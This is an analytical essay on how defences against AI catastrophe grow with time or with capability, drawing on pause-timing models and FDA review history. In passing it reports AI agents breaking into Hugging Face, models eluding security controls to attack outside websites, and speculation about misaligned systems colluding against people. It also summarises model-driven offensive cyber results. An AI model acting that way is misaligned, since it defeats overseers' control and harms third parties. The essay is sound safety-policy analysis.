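# Defensive and institutional capacity that grows with time rather than with frontier AI

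## What it means for safety to grow with time

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Many researchers and governments think these models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, or because people lose control of the models. Developers build some protection into the models by training them to refuse dangerous requests. Protection also comes from outside the models, as when governments set up institutes whose staff know how to test AI, software firms close security holes, and health agencies stock masks and prepare to make vaccines quickly. *Defensive capacity* is the staff, rules, equipment and technology that lower the chance or the harm of a catastrophe at a given level of AI capability.

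A *calendar-time gain* is a fall in risk that would come with time and sustained effort even if frontier AI stopped advancing. In December 2026 Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised organisations to take services off the internet if they do not need to be there, replace passwords with passkeys, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledged that none of this advice was new. A large organisation may need years to follow it, but the resulting protection is a calendar-time gain because no step requires a better AI model than those that exist.

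A *capability-driven gain* is a fall in risk that requires someone to build or use a stronger model. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, when the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, it also launched a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has made the model available only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Where Mythos Preview finds a flaw that human experts and weaker models had missed, the repair depended on a model of that strength, and ten more years of ordinary effort might not have produced it.

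### Why the source of the gain matters

Suppose that a society will accept a total one per cent chance of AI catastrophe, spread over several decades, and must decide in which years to take that risk. It has to manage the *hazard*, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Suppose also, using an invented figure, that a year of an ambitious frontier programme uses 0.4 percentage points of that total with today's defences. If defences that improve with calendar time halve the programme's risk every five years, the same year of work would use 0.2 points after five years and 0.1 after ten. If this were the only consideration, anyone able to delay the programme should do so.

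If only running the programme makes it safer, waiting ten years leaves the first year's risk at 0.4 points. A careful early start reduces the risk of later years. If each year of operation halves the risk for the next, the total (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 and so on) never exceeds 0.8 points, so the whole programme stays within the allowance.

Knowledge of a technology's dangers can likewise grow as time passes while the technology's scale stays the same (*learning by waiting*), or through developing or deploying more of it (*learning by doing*). Economists have modelled both formally. Real programmes will involve both, so the practical question is how much of each.

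Time is only a stand-in for the money, labour and practice that lower the risk, and a defence on which nobody works will be no better in 2030 than it is now. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) write in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that societies adapt to a new danger spontaneously to some extent, but that adaptation usually benefits from planning. In their British examples, pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood the harm. A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, dates the fall in road deaths from around 1970, when the number of vehicles was still rising, and credits seat belts, crumple zones and airbags, along with enforcement and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

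Neither text separates these causes, so the road example shows a mechanism but gives no rate that could be applied to AI. The example is also a favorable one, because cars changed slowly enough for engineers and legislators to spend decades catching up, whereas Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place. Any forecast of how much safety will improve with calendar time therefore depends partly on assumptions about budgets and about whether people will continue the work.

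### The standstill test

The *standstill test* is a thought experiment that helps to sort defences by whether, and how fast, a given capacity would keep growing if nobody built a stronger model from today on. The answer depends on what frontier AI contributes to that capacity. People may need frontier AI as an object of study, as a tool, or as a reason to act.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 to evaluate advanced models, needs frontier AI to study. In a UK government announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described its purpose as building "scientific capability inside government to understand these systems as they evolve". If the systems stopped evolving, the staff would still have a lot to learn about the existing ones, and more time to study them thoroughly. Their expertise would probably keep growing for some years and then level off,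 though this is a guess, because frontier AI has never stopped advancing for long enough to test it.

Defences that use AI are harder to classify, because they do not necessarily need *better* AI. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, suffered a break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how the company used GLM-5.2, a model already available to anyone, to help defend itself. GLM-5.2 would still have been available if frontier development had halted. Defenders are far from finished putting existing models to use, and the protection they have yet to gain from doing so counts as a calendar-time gain, even though it involves AI. Protection that uses AI fails the standstill test only if it depends on a model nobody has built yet.

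It is unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed to that defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. A halt would leave attackers as well as defenders with today's models.

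Advances in AI can also prompt defenders to act. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint call to action because AI was speeding up cyber threats. Similarly, Haigh said in December that the protective tools and standards already exist, but implementing them has become urgent. A capability can have this effect even before it spreads. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid to harden infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to become common.

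This kind of defence may fail the standstill test in practice even though it passes on technical grounds. Engineers could keep replacing old systems during a halt, but the boards and ministers who pay them might well lose interest once the alarming news stopped.

### How defences lose value

Capacity also shrinks, in two ways that respond differently to a halt. *Depreciation* is the loss of capacity over time through staff turnover, budget cuts, lost skills or expired stock. Masks expire and experienced evaluators leave for better pay whether or not AI advances. *Obsolescence* is the loss of a defence's value because advances in AI capability have changed the threat, even though the defence itself has not deteriorated.

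In late 2026, new models made AISI's hardest cyber range obsolete. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that AISI has models attack as a test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model first completed an earlier range, a small and weakly defended company network, in April. The institute then built harder ones, up to Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s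 hardened cyber range* (2026).

The result is better evidence about tests than about defences. The test represented five months of skilled work, and it lost most of its use for measuring frontier models at once. It is much less certain that well-defended companies have become equally exposed. Help Net Security lists AISI's caveats: the models ran without their safeguards, no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Haigh added that the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

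A real defence can also become obsolete. Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users' machines, so anyone who can work backwards from the fix to the flaw has some time to attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Even if the developers are as careful as before, a delay that was tolerable when this work took scarce human skill is more dangerous when a downloadable model can do it.

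A halt in frontier AI would not slow depreciation. It would greatly slow obsolescence but not end it, because people would keep finding better ways to use existing models. AISI noted that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could all improve on its Zero Energy results. A capacity that needs constant renewal, such as a trained staff, may therefore gain less from a halt than one that lasts once built, such as a program rewritten to remove a whole class of flaws.

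### Adaptation and the time available for it

Bernardi and colleagues offer the most developed vocabulary for defences outside the model. They define *societal adaptation* as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Their framework has five events in sequence: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. "Capability-modifying" measures act on the first two events, for example by training a model to refuse requests or limiting who has access. Adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from doing its initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

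Their running example is spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. Without changing any AI model, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to obtain (avoidance), train staff to recognise the messages and restrict who can open sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that thieves cannot trust what they steal (remedy).

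Defensive capacity is slightly broader than adaptation because it includes the expertise of officials who examine a model before its release and so influence how it spreads. The two overlap most in what Bernardi and colleagues call *resilience*, a society's capacity to adapt by repeatedly assessing risks, assessing possible responses, implementing those responses and measuring whether they work. Each cycle takes time. Implementation can stall because the public or the government does not understand the problem, no institution has the skill or money to act, or countries fail to coordinate.

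The cycle also has a deadline, because dangerous capabilities get cheaper. Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this trend. Training the best model costs more every year, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls dramatically. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few huge computing centres, but to keep one fixed ability from everybody, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, it has to control ever smaller actors by ever more intrusive means. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

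Toner proposes treating the gap between the frontier and widely available models as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Many of the measures she lists for that period need no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders, and planning for recovery after a large cyberattack. In her definition, the buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a capability. A stricter definition, which is easier to measure, starts it when a frontier model first has the capability and ends it when the capability becomes widely available.

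The stricter measurements compare closed models, which are available only through their developers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

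Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks of general ability. Its newer analysis of cyber alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind. About half a year is therefore a fair working figure for cyber, with no clear trend. AISI warns against applying its result to other fields, so the buffer for biology could be quite different.

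Some tasks may also have no buffer even when there is one on average. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial by the security firm A Security in which two open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones at finding planted flaws in web applications. The trial included no Anthropic models and covered only one narrow kind of work, so it does not overturn the larger measurements.

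Policy can also change the length of the buffer. Toner favours short delays to the release of dangerous capabilities, which make the buffer end later, and better forecasting, which on her definition makes it start earlier. Ding and Anderson report something similar to such a delay in late 2026, when Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, after China's government proposed to ban the export of such technology.

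The buffer concerns misuse by people who must wait for a capability to reach them. It doesn't protect against a frontier model that causes harm by itself, a danger Toner excludes from her argument. The exclusion matters because, as Ding and Anderson note, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the summer of 2026 that models had eluded security controls and attacked outside websites, which happened without any waiting period.

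The *maturation time* of a defence is the time from a decision or first funding to measured protection in use. For misuse, if a defence takes 24 months to mature and the buffer lasts 6, work must start 24 − 6 = 18 months before the frontier reaches the capability. At the ends of AISI's range, 4 and 7 months, the head start becomes 20 or 17 months. Maturation time has the larger effect, since cutting a year from a two-year defence shortens the required head start by a year, far more than any recent change in the buffer.

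Suppose instead that work on the defence begins on the day a frontier model first shows the capability. Attackers get the capability after 6 months and the defence is ready after 24, so society is exposed for 18 months. Halting frontier development on that day would not close the gap, because open-weight developers could still catch up. An 18-month halt just before the frontier reached the capability would close it, if work on the defence began when the halt did and continued throughout.

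## Arguments and formal models on the value of waiting

### The informal dispute

The simplest argument for waiting is that making AI safe takes time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, argues that humanity will survive only if developers have enough time at each stage to ensure that the next generation of models won't destroy it. He therefore wants *capability restraint*, the option of slowing or stopping the development of stronger AI when safety requires it. He expects AI systems to do much of the safety research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he thinks even those systems will need time.

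Carlsmith writes mostly about research on keeping AI under control, and only indirectly about capacity outside the laboratories. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. A country can't use this rule to pause development unless it has already trained people to judge whether companies meet the standards, so some outside capacity has to exist before a pause, however much more develops during it.

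Waiting is also worth more if rivals wait too. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if it is first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), 60 per cent if its rival is first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The country has reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. The figures are made up, but they show how two wary countries might both slow down even if neither could force the other to.

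He admits that restraint could do harm by concentrating power in whoever enforces it. It could also create an *overhang*, a stock of unused progress that reaches an unprepared society all at once when the restraint ends.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a debate between Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about how much warning the world will get of dangerous AI. Narayanan's main worry is lack of preparation. He thinks people build defences by meeting weak versions of a threat. Defenders can respond to weak models as they spread and strengthen the response as the models improve, but society has no "immune system" if the first model to spread is a very strong one. He thinks many proposed safety measures make the world more fragile because they keep threats out completely until they fail, which leaves society unprepared.

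Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, doubts that defenders would keep up. Narayanan relies on AI to help contain AI, but she argues that powerful systems with the wrong goals might cooperate with one another against people. She also worries that companies may use their best systems mainly to build better ones, so the rest of the world would never be exposed to the intermediate versions.

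Their dispute still leaves room for calendar-time gains. During a halt, defenders could keep gaining experience with today's models, though this would prepare them only for threats as strong as those models pose. Narayanan also does not think every defence requires exposure to AI. He considers the world badly prepared for pandemics even without AI, and wants governments to spend heavily on preparing for them. To prevent AI-assisted bioterrorism, he prefers screening orders for dangerous materials and checking buyers' identities to pausing AI.

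Cotra presses Narayanan with a hypothetical trial in which an AI talks random high-school students through making smallpox. He replies that he could then support some version of a pause, provided the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the ability from attackers. The second condition requires openly available models to be well behind the frontier, so the adaptation buffer limits how long it could hold.

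Zach Stein-Perlman, who has written on slowing AI, argues that time is more valuable when AI is stronger. If he is right, anyone who can slow AI only once should wait until late in development to do it. That is good advice for helping researchers who need a strong model to study, but poor advice for building defences outside AI, such as vaccine plants or trained inspectorates, which take years to build and so benefit more from extra time early on.

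### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists have studied the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, sort the earlier work by how society learns. They place Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) under learning by waiting, and Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) under learning by doing.

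Much depends on whether a model assumes that people learn by waiting or by doing. If people learn only by waiting, keeping a technology at a small scale delays its benefits but doesn't reduce what they learn. If they learn only by doing, holding it back also stops the learning, so a regulator knows no more after a pause than before it. In either case, learning about a danger does not provide a defense against it. For example, officials may know exactly which pathogen a model can help to make and still have no vaccine.

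Koh and Sanguanmoo allow both kinds of learning in one model. They track a technology by its level *l*, which is how far a firm has developed or deployed it, and by the date *t*. Information can grow with either, and some of it requires both, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for a long time. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows for certain which. Nobody can lower the level again, so a firm that scales up a bad technology leaves society with the harm.

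A regulator oversees this firm, which is more willing than society to take risks because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but she doesn't know how much more it knows or exactly what its preferences are. She therefore looks for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee, meaning the highest expected benefit to society if the firm's knowledge and preferences are the least favourable possible.

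That policy is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator caps the level for each date and revises the cap as she learns more. The firm may choose any level up to the cap. To find the cap, the regulator works out the path she would choose if she ran the technology herself, using only her own information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo first show that no policy can guarantee more than the regulator's own choice of path delivers, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, and in that case no policy can beat that path. They then show that the speed limit never delivers less. A firm stays below the cap only when it has bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping in case bad news arrives. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, any slowdown that is worth it for the firm is worth it for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels,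 the speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it halfway.

In the basic model, society learns more as time passes, but a bad technology stays bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo then sketch an extension in which a bad technology can become good, at a rate λ(*l*,*t*) that does not rise with the level *l*. They suggest that harms might become manageable through institution building, because economic policies and legal rules take time to implement, or through technical progress, such as AI safety research or vaccines. If the rate were, say, 2 per cent a month, society would have a 38 per cent chance of having the harms under control after two years and a 70 per cent chance after five.

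This is the clearest formal statement of a calendar-time gain, and the adaptive speed limit remains the best policy once the regulator allows for that gain. But the assumptions about defensive capacity are strong. The rate cannot rise with *l*, which rules out by assumption any gain from stronger AI speeding up the building of defences. The technology can move from bad to good but not back, so the model cannot represent an institute losing its staff. The rate depends only on the date and the level, not on money or effort, and Koh and Sanguanmoo give no values for it. Their result identifies the best policy for a regulator if institutions mature with time, but does not establish whether they do.

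They also do not conclude that governments should already have stopped AI. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because stronger systems had since caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from further scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Why faster progress does not always justify a longer wait

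If safety improves with time, the best length of delay depends on how fast it improves, though not in an obvious way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient who needs a risky operation. A better surgeon may turn up later, but the disease may kill the patient first.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 more years to live on average, a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. A successful launch would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. Let *p* be the chance of failure if the launch happened now, and *r* the continuous yearly rate at which safety work lowers that chance. Let *a* = 1/40 and *b* = 1/1400 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Expected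 remaining life is then longest if the launch happens after

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*a* + *r*)/(*a* − *b*)] years,

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

If *p* = 50 per cent and safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives no wait, since more people would die of old age during the delay than the extra safety would save. If the work removes 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. The wait falls to 3.9 years at 50 per cent a year and 1.7 years at 90 per cent, because most of the risk is soon removed. The wait is therefore longest when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to justify a delay.

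Bostrom uses one rate for alignment research and "other precautions" together, so his model cannot separate what laboratories achieve from what institutions achieve. The waits are short partly because this paper counts only existing people, some of whom die during each year of delay. He notes that in his earlier work, which also counted future generations, even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

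In a more detailed version, the rate of safety progress changes as AI advances. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), researchers must study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall": weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of somewhat slower progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and very little after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once AGI has been built. In some of these, it is also worth speeding up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner. The windfall could be the mechanism behind Stein-Perlman's claim, though Bostrom assumed these rates rather than measuring them.

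The windfall goes mainly to people who can work on the system itself. A health agency that needs four years to build vaccine capacity gets no such windfall, and hurrying towards AGI leaves it less time to finish. Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore good advice only if most of the protection comes from studying the finished system.

Outside defences could still matter a great deal to his argument in another way, by making a pause less dangerous. He thinks that if death rates change suddenly when AI approaches AGI, they are more likely to rise, for example because more people can make biological weapons. A rise would make a pause more dangerous and the best pause shorter. Biological preparedness would hold the death rate down while researchers use the pause.

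Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, two of which directly concern institutions. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. Badly designed rules may also fill everyone's time with compliance work that doesn't reduce the risk, in which case an agency could grow for years without adding defensive capacity. He attaches no probabilities to these outcomes.

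### The value of one month's delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) calculates the value of a one-month delay. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model follows one AI laboratory from the first system that fully automates software engineering to a system that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Throughout, the laboratory divides its growing computing power among paying customers, research on stronger models, and safety research.

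Gan models danger as coming from two sources. *State hazard* comes from running the current model and accumulates for as long as it runs. *Step hazard* comes from building a stronger model and depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. Gan adds the two and multiplies the sum by e^(−*S*), where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves both hazards for every later model.

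Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 per cent.

Now suppose the laboratory stops advancing for a month and afterwards follows exactly the path it would have followed anyway. During the month it adds an amount *m* to its safety knowledge, which removes roughly that fraction of all the hazard still ahead, *A*. It also spends an extra month exposed to the model it already has, at hazard *w*. The month therefore saves

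*v* = *mA* − *w*

of cumulative hazard. Delay is worth having, as far as safety goes, when *v* is positive.

Gan takes estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI. The group judges that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a strict system of outside safety assessment would cut the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, for the pause to reduce risk this much, a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. At the start, therefore, *v* = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117.

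Gan stresses that these inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements and "not estimates". The figure of 0.117 is not evidence that pausing works, because Gan assumed a successful pause when calculating it. The change in value over time is more informative. The value falls throughout the 18 months and becomes negative at month 15.9. By then the existing model is dangerous to keep running, and less of the hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The value becomes negative at month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it gives everything to customers and learns at half the usual speed.

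Protection in this model comes only from what the laboratory learns. The model leaves out regulators becoming more competent and outsiders hardening software, so Gan cannot use it to estimate how much protection would build up outside the laboratory during the delay. He finds that if safety research is useless, limits on computing power that slow development by a year raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every dangerous level.

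A cap on monthly hazard can go wrong in a similar way. If research is a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, and the hazards are rescaled to keep the full-speed risk at 75 per cent, a laboratory that slows down enough to obey Gan's cap finishes up to 52 months late. The total risk is then 20 percentage points higher than at full speed, because the monthly hazard, though low, lasts for years.

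An early pause can appear to help even if nothing is learned and no defence improves. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points when safety research achieves nothing. The laboratory's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it later moves through the most dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. Gan warns that this result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If very fast progress is more dangerous than that, the catch-up becomes the overhang that Carlsmith and Bostrom fear.

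### When a later pause is better

Stein-Perlman's and Bostrom's view that late time is worth more can be tested in this framework. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its computing power from capability research to safety. If research is equally productive throughout and all knowledge stays useful for later models, pausing immediately is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. Pausing immediately is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, which outweighs the higher productivity later.

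Knowledge may also go out of date as models change. If only half of it survives from the first model to the last, the best time to start the pause moves to month 2.1, but this lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points compared with pausing immediately. A later pause is clearly better only if knowledge goes out of date and research also becomes more productive. If half of the knowledge goes out of date and research productivity triples, the best start is month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

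The dates are sensitive to the pace of development. When Gan lengthens the full-speed period from 18 to 36 months, loss of knowledge alone moves the best start to month 21.3, though the gain is still only about one point.

According to a footnote, this comparison excludes "calendar-dependent learning", meaning knowledge that grows with the date, whatever the laboratory does. Outside institutions might provide that kind of growth, so Gan's timing results do not directly apply to them. His reasoning still suggests that an early pause is better if outside defences grow at a steady pace and keep their value, because more of the danger still lies ahead. It also suggests that a later pause becomes more favourable if those defences quickly become obsolete, as it does when the laboratory's knowledge goes out of date.

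### How fast outside defences would have to grow

Gan's formula allows a rough estimate of how much outside defences would have to improve to justify a pause, though Gan does not calculate this himself. If the laboratory learns nothing during the pause and only outside capacity grows, delay breaks even when *mA* = *w*. Outside defences must therefore remove later hazard at a monthly rate of *w*/*A*, which at the start is 0.00235/1.386, or about 0.17 per cent. The table extends the calculation to later dates. The calculation is a first-order approximation that is accurate only for short pauses and keeps Gan's hazards fixed.

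| Month at which the pause begins | Later hazard that outside defences must remove per month | Equivalent time to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% | 34 years |
| 6 | 0.39% | 15 years |
| 12 | 1.4% | 4 years |
| 15 | 4.8% | 14 months |
| 15.9 | 8.3% | 8 months |

Until about month 11, even defences that took five years to halve the danger would be enough to justify a short pause. By month 15.9, they would have to reduce it as fast as the laboratory's own safety research does in Gan's scenario. It is hard to imagine a legislature or a building programme working that fast.

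The gain from delay can be small even when the test is passed. If outside defences removed 1 per cent of later hazard a month, the first month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by about 0.0115, a tenth of the reduction when the laboratory's research continues. A full year's pause at the start would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 71.5 per cent. The calculation also leaves out all the other harms of delay, including the deaths that dominate Bostrom's calculation.

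The break-even rates would be the same with a lower figure than the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent, because scaling all the hazards down leaves the ratio of *w* to *A* unchanged. Many people would dispute the 75 per cent, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were between 5 and 10 per cent. The rates do depend on his assumption that state and step hazard are equal at full speed, and would roughly double if all the danger came from operating models. Obsolescence also raises them. If half of the added protection lapsed between the first model and the last, the rate needed at the start would be 0.27 per cent a month instead of 0.17.

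A more serious limit is that these rates refer to loss of control. Masks and vaccines would help against that only in some scenarios, whereas secure data centres and competent inspectors might help in many. Misuse would require new estimates of *w* and *A*. The danger of standing still would probably be higher relative to the danger ahead, because existing abilities would keep spreading to more people during a pause at the frontier.

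Outside defences might also make it possible to meet limits on hazard and delay that laboratories could not meet alone. Gan considers a regulator who wants to hold the hazard below 0.0492 a month (about a 4.8 per cent monthly chance of catastrophe) while delaying no stage of development by more than a year. The final model's state hazard would have to fall by a factor of 57, or 5.8 halvings. If the laboratory used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits. If outside defences supplied one of the halvings, that threshold would fall to about 0.47 by the same arithmetic.

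Nobody knows whether outside defences can halve the hazard in that time. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much even a given amount of safety research reduces it. For outside defences, surveyed forecasts of how well safeguards work are about the closest available substitute for such a measurement.

Assuming a steady monthly rate may also be wrong, because many defences give little protection until they are finished. A defence might, for example, take 24 months to mature and then halve all remaining hazard. If work on it began on the first day of Gan's 18-month period, it would be ready six months too late without a pause. A six-month pause at the start wouldn't help, because development would finish just as the defence became ready, and the extra exposure would bring the risk to slightly above 75 per cent. With a 12-month pause, the defence would be ready when development reached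 the stage it would normally reach at month 12. Nearly 90 per cent of the hazard would still lie ahead, so the risk would fall to about 55 per cent, even if the laboratory learned nothing during the pause.

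## How long regulators have taken to become competent

Regulators' expertise, too, may grow simply with time or only as they handle cases. American drug review offers the best evidence, because it has a reform with a known date, good staff counts and a performance measure that goes back to 1980.

### Drug review in the United States

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 1962 the company has had to show that the drug works, not only that it is safe. By 1992 the FDA had thirty years of practice at judging both, but its reviews were still slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*, the process had grown longer over two or three decades, partly because the science had become harder and partly because the FDA's resources were shrinking. Olson (2002), in *How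 Have User Fees Affected FDA*, puts the average review between 1980 and 1992 at about two and a half years. Some of that time may have gone into more careful work, but AIDS activists, patient groups and drug companies all complained about the delay.

Congress responded in 1992 with a law that let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return the agency accepted deadlines. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that fees paid for 7 per cent of drug review in 1993 and nearly half by 2001. The review staff grew from the equivalent of 1,277 full-time employees in 1992 to 2,346 in 2000.

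Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, measured the time from first application to approval for all 1,355 new drugs the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022. The periods in the table are based on when Congress passed or renewed the fee law.

| Period of approval | Median review time |
|---|---|
| 1980 to October 1992 | 26.6 months |
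| October 1992 to November 1997 | 18.5 months |
| November 1997 to June 2002 | 12.2 months |
| June 2002 to September 2007 | 10.0 months |
| September 2007 to July 2012 | 10.0 months |
| July 2012 to August 2017 | 10.6 months |
| August 2017 to 2022 | 8.1 months |

Measured by speed, the reform took between four and nine years to mature. GAO found that the median review time for priority drugs, those that promise a large improvement on existing treatments, fell from about 21 months in 1993 to 6 by 1997. For standard drugs it fell from 27 months to 14, but not until 2001. The law may not have caused all of this improvement, since reviews were already getting faster. The agency's own figures show the median falling from 29 months in 1987 to 21 in 1991.

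The political decision took much longer than the reform. Woodcock and Junod trace the idea of the fees to the 1950s in a history written for the FDA, and the agency was still listing its objections in 1983.

Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from money and how much from deadlines. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews both sides. A 2003 study led by Daniel Carpenter found that reviews became 3.3 months faster for every 100 extra staff, and that it made no difference who paid for them. A 2004 study by Olson found that the fee system cut review times by 34 per cent beyond what extra resources could explain, which suggests that the deadlines changed how the agency worked.

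Carpenter's figure of 3.3 months saved per hundred reviewers can't hold across the whole expansion. The FDA added more than 1,000 reviewers, which at that rate would have saved 35 months, longer than the typical review had ever taken in this period. Each new hundred must have saved less time than the last. Forrest and colleagues also warn that Carpenter and Olson led more than half of the 15 studies in the field, often using overlapping data. Still, in both accounts the improvement came from something Congress did and owed little to the passage of time.

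Speed is also an incomplete measure of competence, because a regulator can get faster by checking less. GAO's *FDA User Fees* (1994) pointed out that the data required by the law would not be enough to judge its effect on public health. The later evidence on safety is mixed. Safety withdrawals rose from 1.56 per cent of drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34 per cent of those approved in 1997–2000. The rise was much smaller, from 3.10 to 3.47 per cent, between the eight years before the law and the eight years after it. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to prove anything, and that objection is hard to answer for the longer periods.

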